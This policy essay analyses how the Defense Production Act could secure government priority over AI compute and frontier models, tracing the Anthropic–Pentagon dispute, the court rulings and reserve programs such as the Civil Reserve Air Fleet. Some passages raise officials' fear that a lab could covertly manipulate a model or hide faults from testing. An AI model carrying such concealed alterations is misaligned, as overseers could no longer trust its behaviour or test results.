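In spring 2026 the White House and Anthropic disagreed about computing capacity, with no public sign of a rated order. In early April Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws without human help. The company considered it too dangerous for general release and gave access to about 40 organizations according to Axios' *Scoop*, or about 50 according to other reports. The National Security Agency was using the model even though the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

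Anthropic then planned to add roughly 70 organizations, for a total of about 120. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, the White House opposed this because officials feared that someone would misuse the model and doubted that Anthropic had enough compute to serve so many users without degrading the government's own access. A small group of unauthorized users had already gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release.

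Much of the reporting on compute comes from the Wall Street Journal. The Decoder, summarizing the Journal's account in *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, reported that AI adviser David Sacks and other officials thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the added capacity would take time to arrive.

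Anthropic disputed this. A spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was in talks with the government about "bringing additional parties in." It is unclear how the dispute ended or whether the White House's objection kept any of the 70 organizations out.

Neither side published figures that would show who was right about capacity, though the government could have asked for them. Section 705 of the Act lets the president require companies to provide information, including for studies of what American industry can supply. Officials must first define the purpose and confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data. The Biden administration used the Act's information-gathering powers for its AI reporting requirement.

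A rating would also have been a more precise way to protect the government's access. If the National Security Agency had placed a rated order for a set amount of Mythos use, Anthropic would have had to fill that order first, no matter how many customers it added. The 70 organizations could have used whatever capacity was left. But a rating would not have reduced the risk of misuse, so the White House might have opposed the expansion anyway.

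### A public cloud

The government could avoid some of these conflicts by owning more of its own compute. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, September 2024), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes using the Act to buy graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI accelerator. Government agencies would use the resulting cloud first, and it could later open to researchers and the public.

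Dodge proposes that the government use Title III to buy the chips and Title I to put its order ahead of other buyers'. The money would come from the Defense Production Act Fund, which pays for Title III projects. Dodge argues that GPUs qualify for Title III purchases because they have military uses. He also points out that in 2003 Congress extended the Act to critical infrastructure, including "cyber-based" systems. The president could then determine that a public cloud is necessary because private ones are vulnerable to attack.

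Dodge describes the findings on scarcity and hardship as a condition for any use of Title I. That overstates the requirement, which applies only to controlling the civilian market, and an order for a few thousand chips probably would not do that.

Money is a bigger obstacle. Title III purchases above $50 million need congressional approval, unless there is a national emergency or the president determines that a shortfall would severely impair national defense. Dodge says presidents often waive the requirements. But the Defense Production Act Fund generally cannot hold more than $750 million, apart from the current year's appropriations. At Dodge's price of up to $30,000 for an Nvidia H100, a leading chip at the time, $750 million would buy about 25,000 chips, with nothing left for buildings, networks or electricity. Dodge cites an estimate that Microsoft needed 20,000 eight-chip units, or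 160,000 chips, to add ChatGPT to Bing.

He proposed that Congress raise both limits or make an exception for GPUs. Congress had previously raised the transaction limit to $85 million for high-purity beryllium and $200 million for radiation-hardened electronics. He also suggested building on the National AI Research Resource, a National Science Foundation pilot that gives researchers access to computing through private cloud companies.

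Dodge acknowledges that buying scarce chips takes them from someone else. He cites a 2022 Government Accountability Office report in which experts warned that defense priorities for semiconductors could hurt customers already facing shortages, such as makers of lifesaving medical equipment. Dodge expected new factories to ease the pressure eventually, but they would not help customers waiting for parts that year.

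A more basic objection is that the proposal's main purpose is not defense. Dodge wants a public cloud to compete with a few dominant companies, and ends by arguing that it would "democratize our AI future." That may be a good reason for Congress to fund one, but it is a weaker reason to use an emergency production law. Grabow's complaint that the Act has become a general economic tool was not about Dodge, but it applies fairly well here. In arguing for use of the Act, Dodge also notes that AI could help choose sites for wind and solar farms.

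A public cloud would not help with a sudden emergency unless the government had built it years earlier. The chips also age quickly, and an H100 bought in 2024 would be well behind the best accelerators on sale in late 2026. The government would have to keep replacing them and either leave some capacity idle or fill it with work that could be interrupted.

Still, unlike priority over private machines, a public cloud would let the government design a system for classified work from the start and test its software there before a crisis. If its chips matched those in the worked example, 25,000 of them could handle the 20,000-accelerator DO order without taking machines from private customers, but they would cover only half of the DX order.

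## Priority over models

A public cloud would still need a model to run, and only a few labs make the best ones. In an emergency, the government could ask a lab for faster service from an existing model, the same model without the usage policy, a retrained version, or a copy of the weights. Title I clearly supports faster service, but the legal case weakens as the demand moves further from what the lab already sells.

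Much of the public legal analysis dates from February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to override Anthropic's usage policy. He never issued an order, so no court has ruled on any of these demands.

### Faster service on the usual terms

Businesses often use a lab's models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. When too many requests arrive at once, the lab delays or rejects some. Under a rated order, it would have to answer the government's requests first.

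The government's argument is simple because the lab already sells the service. Rozenshtein calls this use of the Act queue-jumping, and it was not at issue in the February dispute.

The lab could still insist on its usage policy as a regular term of sale, so a government that wants only speed would have to accept the same restrictions as other customers.

Some labs have more than one set of regular terms. Anthropic sells its Claude models commercially and has supplied the Pentagon with Claude Gov, a version for national security users, since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. As of January 2026, the Pentagon policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass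 surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. A rated order for "Claude" would therefore have to specify the model and the terms.

The choice of model can matter more than priority, because a health agency with priority access during a pandemic could still have its prompts refused. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside vendors to fix the problem.

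The lab may not control whose requests run first either. On the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic only supplied the model, either to the department or to a main contractor. It could not see the department's prompts, or change the model or shut it down once it was running. To get more capacity there, the Pentagon would have to order it from whoever ran the machines, probably a cloud company.

The government would have a harder time defending an order for a model that the lab has not released, since the lab can reject orders for items it does not supply. That exception would have been less useful to Anthropic for Claude Mythos Preview, which it had already given to selected organizations.

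### The same model without the usage policy

Hegseth mainly demanded Claude without Anthropic's use restrictions. The government's best argument is that the product would stay the same, with the same weights and capabilities, and only the contract would change. The evidence in the California case supports this, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the Pentagon's policy and could not directly see how the department used the model.

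The government could try to get priority over Anthropic's models with a rated order. Anthropic could reply that the Pentagon was refusing its regular terms of sale, which is a ground for rejecting the order. But the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations begins "Unless otherwise directed by Commerce," so the Commerce Department could order the company to accept.

The government could also use the allocation power. Section 101(a), codified as *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. On its face, that language could let him require the supplier to drop its restrictions. Rozenshtein thinks this broad language arguably favors the government.

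Anthropic would probably argue that the restrictions are part of the service. It does not offer anyone a version of Claude without them, so the Pentagon would be ordering something the company does not sell. The restrictions cover uses for which Anthropic thinks Claude "is not ready," so they look more like safety limits than commercial preferences. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

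The government could answer that armies often push equipment past the manufacturer's limits at their own risk. A truck maker cannot stop the Army from overloading a truck after selling it. However, a lab normally licenses its model rather than selling it, so it has a stronger claim to control how the model is used.

A lab could also read "upon such conditions" more narrowly, as covering only who gets the scarce services the president allocates, for what purpose and for how long. On this reading, the phrase does not let the president rewrite a supplier's contract. The statute does not settle the question.

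Commerce must also spread the burden of an allocation fairly among suppliers, and an order that removes two clauses from one company's contract does not look much like distributing a scarce service. The government would do better to apply the condition to every lab that sells to the Pentagon.

Rozenshtein reports that Charlie Bullock, a legal analyst who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk."

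The government might gain less than it expected by winning this argument. Dropping the policy would not authorize anything the law forbids. It also would not change the model's training, so the model might still refuse some requests. To remove those refusals, an agency would have to ask for a different model.

### A retrained model

To remove refusals or other safeguards built into a model, a lab has to train it further and test the result. The government could argue that the statute requires only that a company be "capable" of this work, even if it has never done it before. The Act's definition of services also includes the development of a critical technology item, which could cover retraining a model for military use.

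The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security already believe the Act lets the government make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. Rozenshtein cites this finding by James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces who now teaches law at Syracuse University.

Baker disagrees, writing that if Congress had meant to include such products, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law." Commerce's default rule supports his view, because it lets suppliers reject orders for services they do not perform. Commerce can override that rule, but only within the power Congress gave it.

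Whether retraining is a new service depends partly on what the lab already does. Anthropic's undisputed evidence in the California case was that it cannot update Claude like ordinary software and must train a new model to replace the old one, which supports the argument that a retrained Claude is a new product. But Anthropic had already built Claude Gov for national security users. Other suppliers were doing similar work by September 2026, when the Pentagon had begun deploying "military-tuned" frontier models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). A lab that has tailored a model for the military would find it harder to claim that it does not offer this service, although it could still argue that removing safeguards is a different job.

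The major questions doctrine would help the lab, because under it courts expect clear language from Congress before they accept that the executive branch has a power of vast economic or political importance. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that a power to "regulate" imports in an emergency statute did not let President Trump impose tariffs. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that Chief Justice Roberts saw no exception to the doctrine for emergency or national security laws. He also counted the lack of historical precedent against the government. Only three justices, including Roberts, supported that part of the opinion, so it does not bind lower courts.

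A lab could make the same point about history, since Baker found that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. The government has a better answer than it had in the tariff case, because Congress plainly wrote Title I to let the president compel private companies. The dispute would be about how far that power extends. Rozenshtein expects the government's position to be harder to defend the further its demands go beyond priority access to existing products.

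The closest precedent is from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI asked courts to make Apple help unlock iPhones, in one case by writing special software. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused one request, concluding that the government wanted a power "that Congress chose not to confer." In the best-known case, in California, the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped its request, so no appeals court settled the question. Rozenshtein thinks the government has a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which expressly authorizes compulsion, but that a court might still hesitate to make a company build something so contrary to its own product.

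Retraining also raises a First Amendment question. If a lab's choices about how its model should answer are expression, an order to retrain the model would force the lab to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* protected some of social media companies' choices in selecting and arranging posts, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends to algorithms. No court has settled whether that protection covers model training.

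The lab's argument would be strongest if the government wanted the model to express particular opinions, and weaker if it wanted better translation of radio traffic. Removing the model's refusal to help select targets falls somewhere in between, since the refusal is both a technical safeguard and a moral position.

### A copy of the weights

If the government had the weights, its own engineers or contractors could retrain the model without the continued cooperation of a reluctant company. The government could therefore find the weights more attractive than a retraining order.

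The government's best argument is that model weights are a product and that labs already supply copies. The Act defines materials to include "products" and technical information ancillary to their use. Anthropic had provided Claude for use on Pentagon systems, where the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model. An order for another copy could seem like a modest addition to what labs already supply.

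But a customer that receives a model to run under license does not normally get the right to copy it, study its weights, retrain it or pass it on. If the lab has never sold an unrestricted copy, it can argue that an unrestricted copy is an item it does not supply. It might also rely on the exception that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) allows for items a supplier makes only for its own use. Any past sales would limit how much the government could order, but a single copy of the weights would give the government the whole product.

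The strongest objection is that the government would be requisitioning property, which the Act no longer allows. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Model weights are valuable largely because so few people have them, so the lab would lose value even if it kept its own copy and the government argued that it had seized nothing.

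Transferring the weights could also be expensive, since there may never have been a comparable sale to limit the price. The lab could claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Each new copy also gives foreign spies another place to steal the weights from, and security support is meant to prevent such theft.

Bullock expects a lab that received an order under the Act to comply under protest, because disobeying is a crime, and to immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which a judge can sometimes grant within days. Complying first works reasonably well for orders for faster service, since the lab can stop if it wins. It does not work for weights, because a court could order the government to delete its copy but could not easily establish who had seen it. A lab would probably ask the judge to act before it handed anything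 over.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's restrictions were already in place, and the Pentagon had not treated them as a security risk.

The dispute began in fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon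 move to another supplier.

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand a general policy. He gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. Amodei and Emil Michael, the official leading the talks, continued to exchange draft terms by email.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government business, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

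These threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is dangerous and the other that it is indispensable. On February 26 Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

About an hour before the deadline on February 27, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He warned that if the company was not helpful during those months, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with civil and criminal consequences, but he did not name a law. The warning was the closest the government came to compelling service after it abandoned its threat to use the Act.

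Hegseth followed with the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out that the ban could have cut Anthropic off from its cloud providers, Amazon and Google. They also cited a Wall Street Journal report that US forces had used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran hours after Trump announced the ban.

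The next day, OpenAI announced its own contract for classified work. It said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, and had more guardrails than any earlier agreement of its kind. These limits sounded much like the ones the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic. But Endrias and Rozenshtein note that the published wording may restrict the Pentagon little more than "all lawful use" would, because it ties the limits to existing laws and Pentagon policies, which the government can change.

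The labs' terms are hard to compare from outside. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reported on the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI using records that his news site, The Intercept, had to sue to obtain.

Meanwhile the Pentagon kept negotiating. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on March 9.

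### Two courts disagree

Anthropic filed two cases because the Pentagon had issued designations under two supply chain laws. It challenged one designation in federal district court in California and the other in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, known as the D.C. Circuit.

The California court blocked the government's measures on March 26 while the case continued. The order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from switching suppliers. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial management of how the military obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict."

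Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government improved after it announced Mythos that month. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17, and NASA reportedly began using the model, as the National Security Agency had. The dispute over Anthropic's capacity followed.

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in the California case, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public, denied the company a fair process, and misused the supply chain law. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude on military systems. Lin treated the threat to use the Defense Production Act as evidence against the government, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security.

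The Pentagon's supporters thought Lin had missed the practical problem. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a "mission-critical AI vendor" creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses. That concern is reasonable even if the designation was illegal. A commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will work, and Michael claimed that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for exceptions. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

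The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design." That fear is partly compatible with Lin's findings, because Anthropic may be able to shape a model during training even if it cannot change it after delivery.

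The Pentagon had already ordered its offices on March 5 to remove Claude within 180 days, or by about September 1. On September 11 it still expected to need until October to move its classified work. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. It had used Claude to analyze intelligence data through a system called Maven, and had to switch to other models.

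Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch. Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude.

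### What a priority right would have changed

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about what the department could do with Claude, not about capacity. The Pentagon already had the model on its classified systems, so a right to be served first would not have settled this dispute. A rated order on Anthropic's usual terms would have left both restrictions in place. To avoid a similar fight, a lab and the government would have to agree on permitted uses as well as quantities.

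Hegseth was also able to exclude Anthropic because other labs were willing to accept his terms and he had about seven months to replace it. In a sudden war or cyberattack, the government would probably depend on whichever model its staff and software already used, so it would have much more reason to compel the supplier than to drop it.

The department's distrust of Anthropic would also have undermined an order to retrain Claude. If officials feared that the company might secretly alter its models, they could hardly trust a new one that its engineers had been forced to produce. The Pentagon tests models before deploying them, but those tests might miss faults that skilled engineers had tried to hide. Officials with those fears would have more reason to ask for the weights.

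The D.C. Circuit's reluctance to interfere with military procurement during a conflict suggests that a lab would struggle to quickly block a wartime order under the Act. Lin's decision suggests that the government would have difficulty defending an order meant to punish a lab for its public statements. Her decision concerned retaliation, so it does not settle whether the government can make a lab change what its model will say.

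Because Hegseth dropped the threat, no judge had to decide whether "upon such conditions" covers a usage policy, or whether Commerce can force a company to supply a model it does not offer. The threat may have influenced other labs whether or not an order would have survived in court.

### Early access is a different right

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 invites labs to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to their models. Early access differs from priority because it would not guarantee the government service in a crisis.

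Suppose a lab plans to release a model on March 1 and lets the government use it from January 30. Officials can spend those 30 days checking whether the model could help someone attack a power grid, and warn utilities about the flaws the model finds. If a large cyberattack begins in September, that early access gives the government no claim on the lab's capacity, so it would have to wait with everyone else or place a rated order.

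The two uses also need different amounts of computing. A small team can learn a great deal about a model from a modest number of requests, whereas defending thousands of networks at once might take a large share of the lab's chips. A lab could therefore offer generous early access with little effect on its other customers, yet months later be unable to serve the government at the scale it needed.

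The government would probably struggle to make early access mandatory under Title I. Unless Commerce directed otherwise, a lab could reject a rated order for an unreleased model on the grounds that it does not supply that item or makes it only for its own use. Before the June order, Anthropic voluntarily briefed officials on Mythos ahead of making it available outside the company.

Early access could still make a later rated order more useful. Officials could learn which tasks the model does well, what it refuses, and how much compute a typical job needs. They could then order a specific amount of use of a model they had already tested, and ask the lab to resolve any refusals before an emergency.

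## What air, sea and computing reserves show

Much of this preparation could go into a reserve agreement, in which companies promise emergency capacity in advance. The US government has had such agreements with airlines since the 1950s. It now has similar ones with shipowners and satellite-tracking companies, and during the COVID-19 pandemic it helped run a looser version for supercomputers.

### How the Civil Reserve Air Fleet works

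The Civil Reserve Air Fleet began with an executive order in 1951, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF)*. It consists of planes that airlines pledge but keep flying for ordinary customers until the Pentagon calls them up. Each plane needs US registration and four flight-deck crews, according to the 521st Air Mobility Operations Wing's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, an Air Force fact sheet. Having four crews lets the plane keep flying while some of them rest.

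Before an airline gets a Pentagon contract, military pilots and maintenance specialists inspect it. Officials also review its safety record and finances every six months, and it must have flown comparable commercial services for a year.

In return, the airlines get peacetime business from the military. In 2024 they carried more than 90 percent of its passengers and 40 percent of its cargo day to day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Still Delivering … After All These Years* (2024). The work includes charter flights, parcel delivery and freight in spare space on scheduled flights. The airlines can also compete to sell discounted tickets to federal employees. An airline that pledges more useful aircraft is entitled to a larger share of the charter work.

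This arrangement costs the government little, because it would have to buy most of these flights anyway. But the business does not always go to the airlines that take on the risk. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2002) found that Boeing 747s flew 94 percent of 946 commercial missions over ten months. More than 40 percent of recent missions neither filled the plane nor reached its weight limit. Using smaller wide-body aircraft for some missions might have cost less and spread the work among more airlines.

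The Pentagon asks airlines to volunteer before it activates the fleet. If too few do, the head of US Transportation Command, which moves the military's people and cargo, can activate one of three stages with the defense secretary's approval. Stage I is for minor regional crises and disaster relief, Stage II for a major war in one region, and Stage III for national mobilization. Depending on the stage, airlines have 24 to 72 hours after receiving an assignment to have a plane and crew ready.

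Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* explains that when airlines' planes are activated, the airlines keep operational control and civil status, fly under the usual civil safety rules, and have a "first right of refusal based on operational risk." The planes generally land short of the battle zone, and the military takes troops and cargo the rest of the way.

The Pentagon pays for the flights at rates set in the contract. Commercial insurers can exclude or cancel cover for war damage, but the Federal Aviation Administration can insure military charter flights without charging a premium, and the Pentagon reimburses the agency for losses.

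Air Mobility Command, the part of the Air Force that manages the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, traces the fleet to the Defense Production Act, but in practice the government relies on contracts with airlines. The Transportation Department still has the Act's Title I power over civil transport, so it could in principle issue orders if airlines pledged too little. An airline that has signed a contract can hardly argue that it does not supply the service, as a lab might if it received a rated order.

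### The three activations

The military first activated the Civil Reserve Air Fleet in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, calling up 17 passenger jets and 21 cargo planes under Stage I. In January 1991, as the air war began, it activated Stage II without warning the airlines, which raised the total to as many as 77 passenger and 39 cargo planes. Chenoweth's 1993 RAND study, *The Civil Reserve Air Fleet and Operation Desert Shield/Desert Storm*, found that commercial airlines carried more than 60 percent of the troops and 25 percent of the air cargo into or out of the region. Those shares include planes the airlines volunteered as well as those the military activated.

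The airlines were paid for their work. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *August 17, 1990* reports 5,460 missions and 726,000 passengers in total, at a cost of $1.4 billion, or about $256,000 per mission.

The operation had plenty of problems, and most of them were not about the number of planes:

- Gaps in the government's liability insurance complicated the first flights, and some of the insurance problems outlasted the activation.
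- Some airlines had little experience with hazardous cargo, and few airports would accept it.
- Ground crews did not always know which plane was coming, so they sometimes built cargo pallets late or to the wrong dimensions.
- Almost 85 percent of the cargo missions went through five airfields, which caused long waits at busy times.
- Airline crews had no secure way to talk to military controllers in the region.

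The lack of secure communications did little harm because the coalition soon controlled the skies. Chenoweth warned that crews might not be so lucky in another war.

Chenoweth's main concern, though, was whether airlines would stay in the fleet. They had just learned that it could really be activated, and the military was about to bring troops home from overseas and buy fewer flights. Chenoweth suggested reserving other federal travel for members, helping them win foreign routes and letting them use military airfields. A two-tier rate for flights was another way to soften the effect of an activation.

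The Pentagon activated Stage I again in February 2003, as it prepared to invade Iraq. GAO had concluded two months earlier that the airlines could supply the required planes and crews on time. According to StrategyPage's *Air Transportation* (2003), the order covered 22 airlines and 78 aircraft, 47 for passengers and 31 for cargo. Air travel had slumped after the September 11 attacks, so airlines could spare planes more easily, and some probably welcomed the military work.

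The most recent activation was much smaller. On August 22, 2021, the Pentagon called up 18 aircraft to help with the evacuation from Afghanistan, about 4 percent of the 450 then in the fleet. Janes' *US begins Civil Reserve Air Fleet missions* lists four from United, three each from American, Atlas, Delta and Omni, and two from Hawaiian. They began flying the next day. None went to Kabul; they carried evacuees onward from bases and temporary havens elsewhere. International travel was still weak because of the pandemic, so the activation is weak evidence of what airlines would give up in a busy year.

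The government has never activated Stage III, the largest commitment in the scheme. In 2003, Stage III would have covered 927 aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Defense taps commercial aircraft for Middle East deployments* (2003), and the airlines would have had 48 hours to supply them.

The fleet had 441 aircraft from 27 airlines in September 2024, less than half as many aircraft as in 2003. Reed (2026), in *Statement of General Randall Reed*, told senators that 29 airlines were under contract, the most on record, and that activation would add 253 aircraft for flights between regions. Reed runs the program as head of Transportation Command, but the membership figures support his view that airlines want to be in it.

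One reason may be that the command tries hard not to activate the fleet. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the command has instead given airlines classified briefings and asked for volunteers. Five companies volunteered, and five or six freighters typically landed in Poland each day with supplies for Ukraine. The command avoided an activation in the same way after the October 2023 attack on Israel. David Atkinson, who manages the program, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that activation is "something we try to avoid" because it disrupts the airlines' business.

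### Paying shipowners a stipend

Government business helps keep some charter airlines running, but the government does not buy enough ocean freight to sustain a merchant fleet, so it also supports ships with cash payments.

The Maritime Security Program, which Congress created in 1996, pays a yearly stipend to the private owners of up to 60 cargo ships. In return, the owners keep the ships under the US flag, with American crews, and make them available to the Pentagon in a war or national emergency. American crews cost more than foreign ones, so many owners would otherwise register their ships abroad. In fiscal 2024 Congress provided $318 million, or $5.3 million per ship.

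A newer program does the same for tankers and now includes ten of them. PolicyRisk's *New Rules Set for U.S. Tanker Security Program Payments* (2026) gives the stipend as $8.16 million per ship per year, which would be about $82 million a year for all ten. The government pays the stipend whether or not there is a war, and pays separately for shipping if it uses the ships.

The rules also let an owner temporarily use foreign-flag ships to serve its commercial customers during an activation, so a shipping line can lose a ship to the military without necessarily losing those customers. The government must pay at least the market rate for what it takes.

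Membership can still lead to restrictions abroad. The Federal Maritime Commission, the US regulator of ocean shipping, is investigating Spain's restrictions on some ships in the program, according to gCaptain's *Maritime Action Plan Takes Center Stage as Congress Reviews MARAD, FMC Budgets*.

### Letting competitors plan together

Most of the wartime shipping plans depend on the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, which covers trucks, trains and port equipment as well as ships. Shipping lines pledge capacity in three stages, as airlines do, and get priority for peacetime military cargo. At the highest stage, owners who receive the stipend must commit all their enrolled ships, and other members must commit at least half their capacity.

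Reed expects the agreement, once activated, to supply nearly 20 percent of the capacity for moving the military's dry cargo (vehicles, ammunition and other goods, but not fuel) to a war. It would also supply more than 95 percent of the sea capacity for resupplying forces with dry cargo afterwards. The government appears never to have activated the agreement, so these are planning figures.

Shipping lines that meet to decide who will carry what normally risk breaking antitrust law, because they are competitors dividing up work. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets companies make a voluntary agreement under government supervision if the president finds conditions that may pose a direct threat to national defense. The attorney general must also find that no less anticompetitive agreement would reasonably do the job. A company that acts within the agreement has a defense against antitrust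 claims, and in some cases against claims for breach of contract.

The government used Section 708 for medical supplies during the pandemic, before President Trump invoked it for munitions. *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) quotes Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, saying it lets suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude." He had been pushing for the measure for nine months, so Section 708 is not a quick tool once a crisis has started.

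Cloud companies and AI labs that tried to agree on how to share emergency work would face much the same antitrust problem as shipping lines. A Section 708 agreement, which no company would have to join, could let them decide in advance which company would host each agency and which would take over if a data center failed.

### The Space Force's reserve

The Space Force's Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve is the most recent reserve modeled on the air fleet. It is a useful comparison because satellite companies, like AI labs, sell a service to customers around the world. Two months before the air fleet was first activated, Chenoweth (1990) concluded in *The Civil Reserve Air Fleet* that the airline model's solutions might or might not carry over to space.

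The Space Force began work on the reserve in 2022 and started with companies that track satellites and debris. In March 2025 it gave four of them three-month contracts worth $1.1 million in total. Breaking Defense's *First Space Force civil reserve 'pilot' contracts go to 4 space watch* (2025) reported that the contracts included extra wartime capacity at a price agreed in advance. The companies also got access to some of the service's war games, and members of the reserve receive intelligence about threats.

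The pilot left out the hardest terms. Officials and companies had not settled when military users would get priority, or whether the Pentagon could order a company to stop serving other customers. Colonel Richard Kniseley, who ran the office in charge, told Breaking Defense that he did not want to wait for a perfect solution and had put "the easier things" in the first contracts.

Those issues were still open after the pilot ended in July 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force's Commercial Reserve Fleet Moves Out of Pilot Phase* reported that some companies feared an order to cut off customers would affect their existing contracts. The Space Force also had not decided who would pay if an enemy damaged a member's satellites. A spokesperson said the more complex parts of the program might need help from Congress, other agencies or other governments.

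The service asked for $7.5 million for the reserve in 2026, enough for contracts with up to ten companies. It planned a three-day live demonstration to find the limits of what companies could supply. On October 22, 2026, it named six companies: Anduril, Intrack, Slingshot, LeoLabs, EOS of Australia and Northstar of Canada. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Picks Six Companies for Commercial Reserve Fleet*, reports that all six already worked with a military office that buys commercial tracking data, so operators knew and trusted them.

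Satellite communications have proved harder. Colonel Tim Trimailo, who now runs the office, told reporters in January that the business is global and more complicated than the service first thought (DefenseScoop, *Space Force advances towards operationalizing commercial reserve fleet in 2026*, 2026). A company that tracks debris can send the same data to many customers at once, but a communications satellite has limited bandwidth, so a military surge takes capacity from other customers. Frontier labs are more like the communications companies in this respect, and they too have customers in many countries.

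### Supercomputers in the pandemic

The nearest precedent for compute is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which the White House, the Energy Department and IBM announced in March 2020. Government laboratories, universities and technology companies offered free computing time, and researchers applied through a single website. One panel judged the scientific merit of each proposal, and the organizers matched approved projects to suitable machines.

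The consortium grew to 43 members with about 600 petaflops of capacity (600 quadrillion calculations per second) and supported more than 100 projects, including searches for possible drugs. Roughly 10,000 to 20,000 Nvidia H100s could match the consortium on the high-precision arithmetic that supercomputers normally use. The DX order in the earlier worked example was for 50,000 accelerators.

No consortium member had a duty to provide computing capacity. The consortium worked because organizations wanted to help and could fit the projects around other work, and because researchers brought software that already ran on such machines. Those conditions might not last through a long war. A company could hardly justify donating a large part of its capacity for months while competitors kept serving customers.

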